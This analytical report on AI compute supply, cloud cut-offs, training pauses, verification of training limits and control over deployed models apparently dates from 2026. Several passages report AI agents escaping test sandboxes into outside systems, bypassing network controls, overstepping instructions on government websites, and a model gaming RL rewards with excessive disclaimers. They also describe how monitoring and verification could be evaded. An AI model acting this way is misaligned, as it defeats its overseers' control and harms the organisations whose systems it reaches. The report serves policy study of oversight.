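On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a site with over 220,000 Nvidia chips, from SpaceX. SpaceX develops the competing Grok models through its division SpaceXAI, and three months earlier Elon Musk had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic badly needed the chips because it had planned for tenfold annual growth, while its revenue and usage had been growing at an 80-fold annual rate.

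SpaceX could spare Colossus 1 because it had moved its own training to Colossus 2. It had also struggled to connect Colossus 1 with its other data centres because of signal delays and mismatched chips, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Constantin (2026) in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. These faults matter less to a tenant that wants to run models for customers, because inference does not need the tight synchronisation that training does (Tom's Hardware).

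Anthropic's lease of compute from SpaceX has changed several times. SpaceX's prospectus in May described payments of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with either side free to leave on 90 days' notice. Musk then said on X that SpaceX had committed to only 180 days before the notice period applied. "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's," he wrote, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. He added that SpaceX might need the compute back if supplies became very tight. Further agreements followed between May and October. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, citing Anthropic's filing of 10 November, reports that the payments will rise to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, up to a ceiling of $120.5 billion. Neither side can give notice before January 2027 on one agreement or before March 2027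 on the other. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates in *Anthropic and SpaceX* that SpaceX could therefore have its chips back by early April under the first agreement and by the end of May under the second.

Musk has also claimed a right to act sooner. He wrote that SpaceX may "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". The press release did not mention this condition, and Euronews (2026) could not confirm that the contract contains it. If it does, its effect depends on who decides what counts as harm. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, presumes that Musk would decide and sees a new supply risk for Anthropic. The clause would give SpaceX an unusually direct way to act on safety concerns, but SpaceX competes with Anthropic and would gain from reclaiming the chips because it could use them for Grok. That would move compute from one frontier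 developer to another without reducing their combined total.

SpaceX also has reasons not to evict Anthropic. One customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Bloomberg has identified that customer as Anthropic. In November Musk said that Anthropic would most likely want another 10 gigawatts, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*, though no contract for this existed. An eviction would hurt Anthropic, but the company could survive it. Colossus 1 holds about 300,000 H100e, a quarter of what Anthropic used at the end of 2025, and Anthropic has since added capacity elsewhere. It has also built software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which makes moving easier.

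Anthropic's other compute suppliers are also its competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell it compute, resell Claude and offer their own models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, and Amazon and Google are also investors in the company. To depend on them less, Anthropic has begun a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases chips itself and pays other firms to house and run them. It still owns little, having spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, compared with $321.4 billion in signed leases that had yet to begin (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Under such leases, Anthropic no longer depends on a competitor's cloud division for access to its chips, but it still depends on the lessor and the operator of the building.

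### What would remain if the hyperscalers refused

The five hyperscalers own 71% of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. If all five agreed to refuse service to a developer, other owners would still hold 29%, or 5.8 million H100e, which is more than three times what OpenAI was using at the time. Using the older estimate that hyperscalers own two thirds, other owners would hold 6.7 million.

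The 5.8 million figure overstates what the developer could get. Chinese companies own about 1 million, CoreWeave 850,000 and SpaceX 550,000. Epoch AI knows of no full breakdown of the remaining 3.4 million or so, but thinks dozens of smaller cloud companies may hold most of it, many of them through projects that governments outside the United States have promoted to build national AI capacity. Tesla has about 120,000 for its own training. A developer would have to negotiate with many of these owners at once, and nearly all of them already have customers or uses for their chips.

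A hyperscaler already rents some of these chips. In the first quarter of 2026, one customer accounted for 45% of CoreWeave's revenue and another for 20%, and Epoch AI considers it almost certain that these were Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft could therefore keep much of CoreWeave's capacity from other customers by maintaining its contracts.

Not all the chips were running, either. If 16 million of the 20 million were in operation, and the hyperscalers owned the same share of those, other owners had 4.6 million usable chips. With a six-month delay in installation, they had 3.5 million. The delay provides a little extra time at most, since the uninstalled chips come into service within months.

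Networking is the more serious obstacle to training a large model. In a conventional training run, thousands of chips work on the same step and must exchange results before any of them can continue, so one slow connection or chip delays all the rest. SpaceX had trouble combining even its own data centres. A developer who rented 2,000 chips from each of 50 small companies would have 100,000 chips of different makes in different countries, and could not run them as one conventional cluster. The compute available for a large training run therefore depends on the number of chips at well-connected sites. Inference is different because each copy of a model can run on its own small group of chips, without contact with the others. For someone who already has the weights and wants to run many copies, 5.8 million is a closer estimate of the usable chips.

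Even for training, these obstacles make a refusal by the hyperscalers harder to evade but not decisive. Meta had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training frontier models by late 2024, according to Epoch AI, and later runs may need several times as many. But CoreWeave and SpaceX each own the equivalent of more than 500,000 H100s, so either could probably supply a very large run. If both joined the five hyperscalers in refusing, the group would hold about 78% of the world's compute, and the other 4.4 million H100 equivalents would either belong to Chinese owners or be scattered among small ones. CoreWeave and SpaceX would add seven percentage points to the group's share, but their refusal would probably matter more than that suggests, because they own some of the few big connected sites that the five don't.

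### What a cloud provider can see and cut off

Most developers get access to chips through cloud companies, and Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that governments use these companies as intermediaries, much as they use banks against money laundering. A provider would secure its data centres, record how much compute each customer uses, verify what customers tell the authorities about their large projects, and cut off those who break the rules. Some of this needs little new technology. For example, a provider can usually tell training from inference because chips in a training run draw power and exchange data in a steady rhythm for weeks, while chatbot traffic rises and falls over the day with user demand.

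It is much harder to know what the computation is for. Providers promise business customers not to look at their data, and the largest customers often occupy whole buildings and install their own software. Newer chips can also keep a customer's data encrypted in memory during processing, so even the machine's owner can't read it. This improves safety by protecting a model's weights from theft by the provider's staff, but it also prevents the provider from inspecting the model.

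A provider can cut a customer off without any inspection, but it may be left holding a copy of the customer's model. Long training runs regularly save the unfinished weights, usually on the provider's storage. A developer with no other copy would have to get this one back or start again. The law would probably favour the developer. Under the Colossus agreements, for example, Anthropic still owns its models and data, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*.

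A provider that has cut off a customer must also recognise the customer if it returns under another name. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office a year later without finalising the rule. The department's November 2026 rule on Chinese companies that rent compute abroad has a related aim and also can work only if providers know who their customers are.

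Identity checks are weakest where sales go through intermediaries. Epoch AI mentions an allegation that Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer Nvidia chips in its data centres than it had ordered, and that the missing chips may have gone to China. In that case, the check would have had to cover the cloud provider itself. A customer can also split its work among several providers, none of which can see all of it unless they share their records.

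Providers have cut off customers, though the known cases concern storage, email and websites more than AI training. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, with two Israeli publications, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in Europe. Microsoft then investigated, and in September it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. It said it had based the decision on its own business records, without opening the customer's content. By that time, the *Guardian* reported, the unit had already moved the data out, within days of the first article, and planned to transfer it to Amazon.

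Two other cases show how much the speed of a cutoff and the difficulty of replacing the service can vary. In January 2021 Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before it stopped hosting the site, and Parler was offline for about five weeks. Parler needed only ordinary servers, so a developer looking for 100,000 connected AI chips could expect to wait longer. In July 2025 the American company Microsoft suspended email and other services for Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them.

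None of these customers was training a frontier model, and none brought in a third of its provider's revenue. A hyperscaler that cut off OpenAI or Anthropic would lose one of its largest contracts, and Microsoft, Amazon or Google would also damage a company it has invested in. Providers have shown that they can act within days, but they have not yet done so against a customer they depend on.

### Two developers with most of the compute

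The gap between owners and users may change within a few years. In what it calls a naive illustration, Epoch AI (May 2026) assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world's total triples. Their share would then grow by a third each year, reaching about 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five.

OpenAI quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025, and outside forecasters expect both companies to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which Epoch AI thinks would be roughly another fourfold increase. But 20% is the top of Epoch's range for their share at the end of 2025. If they start from 15%, they reach 63% after five years. The result also depends on the gap between the two growth rates. If the world's compute grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, as it has in recent years, and the two companies still quadruple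 theirs, a 20% share becomes 52% after five years. And if four or five developers grow this fast, the share held by the leading two will have to stop growing sooner.

The illustration concerns use, so it would not by itself make OpenAI and Anthropic independent of the companies that rent them chips. The trend also cannot continue for long once the two developers use most of the chips, because their compute can then grow only as fast as the world's supply. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, nearly 1% of the world's economic output. This spending would have to more than double every year for the leading developers to keep quadrupling their compute once they use most of the chips. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI begins to speed up economic growth dramatically.

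## Stopping training runs, alone and together

A frontier developer can stop its own training run without help from a chip maker or a cloud company. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their training for days or weeks in 2026, after their models had broken into other organisations' computers. A developer that stopped all its training for months would fall behind its competitors, so a longer halt probably depends on an agreement among developers and a way to check that they all keep it.

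### How a run stops and restarts

Stopping a run takes one command to the software that assigns work to the chips. The developer loses little, because the program periodically saves a checkpoint, which contains the unfinished weights and whatever else it needs to resume from that point. To restart the run, engineers load the latest checkpoint and repeat only the work done since. They do this often because hardware fails often. Meta reported that when it trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 chips, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, yet over 90% of the time still went to useful training.

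A developer can also return to an earlier checkpoint to undo something the model has learned. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model was in reinforcement learning (RL), a form of post-training in which it attempts tasks and a program rewards good results. It had begun getting rewards without doing the tasks as intended, for example by adding excessive disclaimers to score well for honesty. Anthropic changed the tasks and resumed training from a checkpoint from before the behavior began.

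A long pause hurts a developer mainly by delaying its model. Suppose a run uses 100,000 chips that rent for $3 an hour each. Two weeks' rent is about $100 million, but that money isn't wasted if the developer uses the chips for other work during the pause. The developer can't recover the two weeks, which matters if a competitor is only a few months behind.

Executives decide on planned pauses, but in an emergency the decision falls to whoever is on duty. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a procedure in which monitoring software alerts the safety, security and research teams when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the activity. A month later, an OpenAI run failed to stop automatically, and nobody was sure whether it should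 have stopped. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

A developer that stops its largest training run can continue much of its research. Researchers try out ideas in small experiments, and they use finished models to write code and analyse results. If they find a better training method during the pause, the run will need less compute when it restarts, so a six-week pause may delay the next model by less than six weeks. Internal use of models may matter even more. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). A pause that allowed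 this internal use to continue would leave a large source of progress in place.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI immediately stopped the research jobs in which a frontier model could run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed them one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned RL run for longer. OpenAI was also cautious because of early evidence that Astra, its next model, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human guidance. Smaller training runs, product work and most research continued, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*.

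OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August under new security requirements, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), but still held back some smaller experimental runs. It had described the large run as "planned" in August and "restarted" in September, so outsiders cannot tell how far the run had got before the pause, or whether it had begun at all.

OpenAI has not said what the pause cost, only that its new security measures came at great expense. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the compute OpenAI used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds an ongoing overhead of about 20% to the inference compute it monitors.

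Anthropic's summer pause was narrower. It paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks because its models had gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An RL environment is the simulated setting in which a model attempts a task, together with the program that scores the attempt. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, but some environments were still awaiting human review. Anthropic had already frozen all changes to its RL environments for about a month in April because it was producing environments faster than it could check them. During that freeze, it flagged over 10% of them for problems.

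OpenAI's pause in September was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI permanently stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its "most capable models". It did not say which models those were, as Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026) points out. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) links the decision to a separate OpenAI disclosure, made hours earlier, that agents had overstepped their instructions on government websites. But OpenAI's own report gives the 20 September incident as the reason.

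OpenAI ended that pause on 1 October, after 11 days by its own count, and resumed RL and internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The count evidently starts on 20 September, when only one run had stopped. OpenAI announced the wider pause on 25 September, so it may have lasted as little as six days.

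Anthropic's latest delay, to pre-training, did not follow an incident. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety and security work, and over 100 more employees are following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller experiments continue, and Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time, but by no means all.

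Almost everything known about these pauses comes from the companies themselves. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training starts. It accepts that some delay occurred, because Anthropic also reported a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Outsiders have seen a little more of OpenAI's safeguards. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

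If the accounts are accurate, a developer can stop most of its frontier training within days and keep its largest run on hold for weeks. No company has yet tried a pause of many months, or one that stopped the products that bring in its revenue.

### Why a lone pause is hard to sustain

Suppose two companies, Cedar and Elm, are racing to build the same kind of model, and each can pause or continue. The table shows both companies' scores for each outcome, with Cedar's first. Higher scores are better. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters for the argument.

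| | Elm pauses | Elm continues |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Cedar continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Elm pauses, Cedar gets 3 by pausing too and 4 by continuing. If Elm continues, Cedar gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. Cedar therefore does better by continuing in either case, and the same is true of Elm. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both continue and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused.

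A promise to pause doesn't help, because each company still gains by breaking it. A penalty can help if cheating is likely enough to be detected. If the chance of detection is *d* and a company caught cheating loses *F*, then continuing while the other company pauses is worth 4 − *dF* on average. Pausing as promised is worth 3, so *dF* must be greater than 1 to deter cheating. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed 2, which is twice the gain from undetected cheating. With a 10% chance, it must exceed 10.

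The table assumes that each company would most like to race ahead alone, but a company that is frightened enough of what it is building may not want that. Suppose continuing alone is worth only 2. Cedar then prefers to pause if Elm pauses and to continue if Elm continues, so its choice depends on what it expects Elm to do. If *p* is the chance that Elm pauses, pausing is worth 3*p* to Cedar and continuing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so pausing is better when *p* is above one half. Companies in this position need assurance about each other more than they need penalties. It is hard to tell from public statements which position a company is in, because a company that hopes to race ahead alone would also call on everyone to slow down.

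When OpenAI slowed down in August, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that everyone has a reason to work at breakneck speed and that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race".

Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 is the clearest case of a company acting on this reasoning. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed it to pause training if its models became more capable than it could safely control. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew that commitment, arguing that a lone pause would not make the world safer if other developers carried on. The new policy requires public risk reports every three to six months and lists safety goals. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic describes these goals as "no hard commitments".

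The old pledge was weaker than many people assumed, because it had always allowed Anthropic to revise its commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Anthropic has since paused or delayed some training twice without such a pledge. But competitors and governments can no longer plan on Anthropic stopping at a known point, and that kind of expectation would make *p* high.

The delays Anthropic has accepted are also shorter than its lead. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In October he wrote that holding Claude Mythos back from February to June had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A lone pause of a few weeks or months may be feasible, but a year-long pause would last longer than the lead.

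### Calls for a joint slowdown

In August 2026, employees of frontier developers called for coordination in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic reported that many of its employees and some senior leaders had signed, and it asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for the whole industry to slow down.

People mean different things by pacing. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that it means developers taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a fixed delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A safety standard targets the danger better than a date does, because it delays only developers that are not ready. But a competitor can check whether a developer has kept to a date far more easily than whether a model's alignment is good enough.

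Amodei proposed three steps in an essay on 12 September. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, the companies would coordinate how fast they advance, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators regardless of what others did, because it could take that step alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk also endorsed the essay. None of them committed to a limit on training.

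The second essay, from November, proposes that Congress set limits for everyone. One is a 60-to-90-day wait before a developer may use a new frontier model to help build a more capable one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, with exemptions for safety and security work. If a developer finished a new model every 120 days, the 14-day rule would keep the newest model out of capability research about 12% of the time, compared with 50% to 75% under the proposed law. UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors, which is plausible. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence instead.

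Amodei considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees. He thinks making the risks very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so will probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate. If China proved determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. The dispute depends largely on how long it will take to learn to control much more capable systems. Amodei estimates that American companies lead Chinese ones by at most roughly six to twelve months, which might be enough if that work takes months, but not if it takes years.

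### The antitrust obstacle

Anthropic probably asked for a "lawful" mechanism because competitors that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement among competitors that does nothing but limit output as illegal, whatever its benefits. A promise among AI developers to delay their next models could look like such an agreement, since it would also spare each of them the expense of keeping up with the others.

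Safety is an uncertain defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous structures, but the court rejected this as a justification for suppressing competition. Developers would have a stronger case for a common safety standard, such as a rule that nobody trains a model with access to the live internet, because companies that met it could still train as much as they liked. A common start date for training or a cap on compute would be harder to defend.

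Antitrust law allows each developer to pause by itself and say so publicly, and it allows developers to lobby together for legislation that binds them all. A government can also remove most of the antitrust risk. Congress could exempt a safety agreement, and the Defense Production Act already gives companies an antitrust defence when they take part in voluntary agreements that the president has sponsored for national defence. Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle to a private pact, but only a small one if the US government wants the slowdown.

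### The United States and China

In September 2026 President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about the dangers of AI and to coordinate on keeping it safe. The US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. A further exchange was due by November. The agreement set no limit on either country's AI training.

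Trump did not see the talks as a step towards a slowdown. He told reporters afterwards that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot and would keep it that way. An incident channel could still help with a later agreement because each side would learn how the other reports its failures, but it would not show either side what the other is training.

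### How to verify a limit on training

Scher and Thiergart describe how inspectors could check a possible agreement between the two governments that nobody would train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Inspectors would locate the AI chips, rule out the sites that could not support a large run, and find out what the remaining sites were doing. Each site would keep a register of its work, measured in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). A site would pass if its unaccounted-for chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run.

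Inspectors enforcing a ban on training runs would have little margin for error. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 35 million H100 chip-hours if the chips reach 40% of their rated speed. At the end of 2025, the world's working chips could supply that much in just over two hours, and about 11.5 billion chip-hours in a month. Inspectors who accounted for 99% of a month's chip-hours would still leave 115 million unexplained, enough for three forbidden runs of this size if someone could pool them.

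The table uses ratings from Ansari and from Scher and Thiergart to show which methods are ready and what could escape each one.

| Method | Readiness | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and site inspections | Ready, if governments grant access | Undeclared chips and sites |
| Cloud companies' records | Ready | Private data centres; work split among several providers |
| Power monitoring | Ready for large sites | Small sites; the difference between AI training and other heavy computing |
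| Workload classifiers | Ready where operators cooperate | Training disguised as other work |
| Limits on network connections | Needs minor changes to existing technology | Training methods that need little communication |
| Re-running declared work | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Work left out of the declaration |
| Meters on chips | Needs years of research and deployment | Chips without a meter |

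**Counting chips.** Inspectors could start counting chips at once. They would visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. Undeclared chips are harder to track. By Epoch AI's estimates, smugglers brought enough chips into China in 2024 and 2025 for three to sixteen clusters of 100,000 H100s each. Factory records would help inspectors track new chips, but they cannot show where old ones went.

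**Monitoring power.** A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs more than 125 megawatts, which is hard to hide from the grid operator. Infrared cameras can also pick up the heat. If the owner divided the chips among twenty sites, each would draw a little over 6 megawatts and attract much less attention. Ansari cites BLOOM, an older language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 150 kilowatts. Nobody has published how often power monitoring would mistake climate simulations or other scientific computing for AI training.

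**Classifying the work.** A classifier's errors add up when it checks many jobs. Suppose inspectors use one to check 10,000 jobs, 10 of which are forbidden training runs, and its 95% accuracy in the cooperative tests holds for both forbidden and permitted jobs. It would probably catch nine or ten of the forbidden runs but also raise about 500 false alarms, and inspectors would need further evidence to tell the forbidden runs from the false alarms. If a state disguised its training, the classifier would probably miss more of these runs.

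**Limiting the network.** Scher and Thiergart consider limiting the network one of the more promising methods. Inspectors would allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only slow ones to the outside. The group could still serve many users, because text takes up little capacity. Conventional training across groups would become impractical, because the update chips exchange at every step is about as large as the model. Sending a one-terabyte update over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than two hours, so a run with 100,000 steps would need 25 years for communication alone. Newer methods compress these updates or exchange them less often, so the limit would not be foolproof. It would also be weaker against RL, where much of the computation consists of a model attempting tasks on its own.

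**Re-running samples.** Inspectors could re-run a random sample of the work listed in a site's register and compare the results. They would need the developer's code and data, so both sides would have to trust the data centre doing the re-runs not to leak them, and no such data centre exists yet.

Meters might not require a new generation of chips. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in under two years and then add it to chips already in use. Ansari expects a longer wait, but argues that inspectors don't need tamper-proof devices. Devices that show when someone has interfered with them may be enough, like the seals that nuclear inspectors use.

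Staff can also provide evidence. A secret run on 100,000 chips would involve many engineers, and Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to work well for verifying many kinds of claim. They conclude that countries could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, mainly by using physical access in place of technology that isn't ready. This would require each government to admit foreign inspectors to some of its most valuable data centres. Verification today therefore works best against a single large run at a known site, and worst against a state that hides its chips or spreads the work over many small sites.

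### Few participants with much at stake

Some people think an agreement is feasible because so few parties would have to join it. Five American developers and a handful of Chinese ones do most frontier training, and two governments have authority over nearly all of them. If each party has a 90% chance of keeping the agreement, independently of the others, the chance that all keep it is 81% for two parties, 59% for five and 12% for twenty. Members of a small group can also watch each other more closely and respond when one cheats. In the first version of the game, Elm gains 1 by cheating once. If Cedar then never pauses again, Elm gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round, so it soon loses more than it gained.

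This reasoning fails if the parties believe the race has a final winner, because a company or state that expects a permanent advantage from the first very capable system has little reason to fear what its rival will do in later rounds. The stakes also affect how likely each party is to keep its word. If two parties each have a 60% chance of complying, both will comply only 36% of the time, whereas five parties at 90% will all comply 59% of the time. Amodei's insistence that authoritarian states must not build AI first and Trump's remarks about keeping the lead both suggest that American leaders see the contest with China as something like a race with a final winner.

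A short slowdown among American developers has better prospects. There are few of them, several of their leaders have asked for a slowdown, and Congress could require it and remove the antitrust risk. But the United States might lose much of its lead over China in six months, and Chinese developers would have no duty to wait. A slowdown of several years would need China's consent and an inspection system that neither government has yet agreed to allow.

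## Running models: who can switch off, restrict or change them

A pause in training leaves finished models running. Who can stop them depends on where the weights are and who runs the servers and software around them, often someone other than the developer.

### The parts of a model fleet

When an office worker asks ChatGPT to summarise a report, her request first reaches a gateway that checks her account. A filter then scans the request for forbidden content. A router picks which version of the model will answer and sends the request to servers that hold that version's weights in memory. The model writes its answer in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and a second filter may check the answer before the worker sees it. Other companies' software reaches the same models through an API (application programming interface), a channel for requests between programs, and identifies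 itself with a secret code called a key.

An agent, a model that carries out tasks with little supervision, also needs tools. The model only produces text, so when it needs to open a website or run a program, it writes an instruction. Ordinary software carries out the instruction and sends back the result, which may happen hundreds of times in one task. If that software stops sending results, the agent stops, but any programs it has already started on other computers keep running.

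Each part of the fleet offers a different way to intervene. The times in the table are rough estimates for a well-prepared company.

| Part | Who can act on it | How fast | What a user or agent notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Whoever holds a copy | About a day to restore an older version; weeks to retrain | Different answers |
| Servers | The service's operator, the cloud company, the building's operator | Minutes | Every request fails |
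| Routing | The service's operator | Minutes | An error, or answers from another model |
| Accounts and keys | The company that issued them | Minutes | Only the blocked customer's requests fail |
| Filters | The service's operator | Minutes for a simple rule; days or more for a new classifier | Refusals and interrupted answers |
| Tools | The company running the agent's software, or the owner of the tool | Minutes | The agent can still write, but its actions fail |

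In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flatter users excessively, and OpenAI had to change the deployed model quickly. By its own account, it first rewrote the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede each conversation, on a Sunday night. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

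Developers also routinely switch off old models. OpenAI gave six months' notice that GPT-5 would leave its API on 11 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Programs that request GPT-5 after that date get an error. Versions that customers have adapted stop working the same day, because they also run on OpenAI's service. Google instead sends requests for some retired models to newer ones, so customers' programs keep working, though the answers, speed and price change (TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026)). In an emergency, a developer could replace a dangerous model the same way without interrupting the service.

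Much of the technology for finer control already exists. *Beyond Training* rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use and finds that fifteen rest on technology that large providers already sell or run. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, although a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five. The ratings are for cases where the company running the model cooperates and its users have limited skill. A more capable user can divide a forbidden project among many accounts so that none looks suspicious. None of the twenty methods is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

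### Who keeps control in five arrangements

A developer controls all six parts only when it runs the service itself. The table compares this with four other common ways of supplying a model.

| Arrangement | Who runs the model | Can the developer switch it off? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer, often on rented chips | Yes |
| Another company's cloud | Usually the cloud company | Usually only with the cloud company's help |
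| A customer's closed network | The customer | No |
| Another firm's product | Usually the developer, which answers requests from the product | Yes, within the terms of the contract |
| Published weights | Anyone with a copy and enough chips | Only the copies it runs itself |

On its own service, a developer can stop every copy of a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It can also take milder measures, such as blocking one account or removing web access, because it runs the gateway, the filters and the tools.

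**Another company's cloud.** Amazon and Google sell access to Claude through their own cloud services and set their own retirement dates for it, according to TecAdmin. A complete recall of a Claude model would therefore require action from several companies. Anthropic's contracts may let it demand a recall, but the terms are private, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly the cloud companies would have to respond. The cloud company also knows who the customers are, so it is better placed than the developer to block one of them.

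**A customer's closed network.** Military and intelligence agencies run some models on networks cut off from the public internet. In August 2026, US federal judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to its models in national security systems, according to MeriTalk. The government had argued in its legal dispute with the company that such access could make Anthropic a supply chain risk. Lin based her finding on the legal record, not on a technical inspection, but the finding is consistent with how closed networks work. If Anthropic discovered a dangerous flaw in one of these models, it could warn the customer and offer a corrected version, but only the customer could switch the model off.

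An army has good reason to want a model without a remote off-switch, since anyone who gained control of the switch, including an enemy, could shut the model down. Copies in the most sensitive uses are therefore likely to be among the hardest for a developer to recall. The developer's remaining influence comes from the behaviour it trained into the weights, the terms of its contract and its freedom to withhold newer models.

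Many people use a model through another company's product. That company holds the customer accounts and designs the tools, while the model's developer answers requests sent with the company's API key. The developer can revoke the key, which cuts off the model for all of the product's users at once. It may know little about individual users, which makes it hard to block only one of them.

**Published weights.** A developer cannot take back weights it has published. Cursor, an American maker of software for programmers, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models* reports that Cursor told two congressional committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models. Whether to stop using Kimi K2.5 was Cursor's decision, because Moonshot AI could not withdraw Cursor's copy.

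Anyone holding published weights can also train the model further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. Filters outside the model can still work after this, but only if whoever runs the copy keeps them in place. Cutting off the developer's chips does not disable copies already released either. Reflection, an American startup that develops open models, rents chips at SpaceX's Colossus 2 for $150 million a month, and Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that either side can end the lease on 90 days' notice. SpaceX could therefore interrupt Reflection's training, but this would not affect copies of Reflection's models that other people run.

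### The Cursor cut-off

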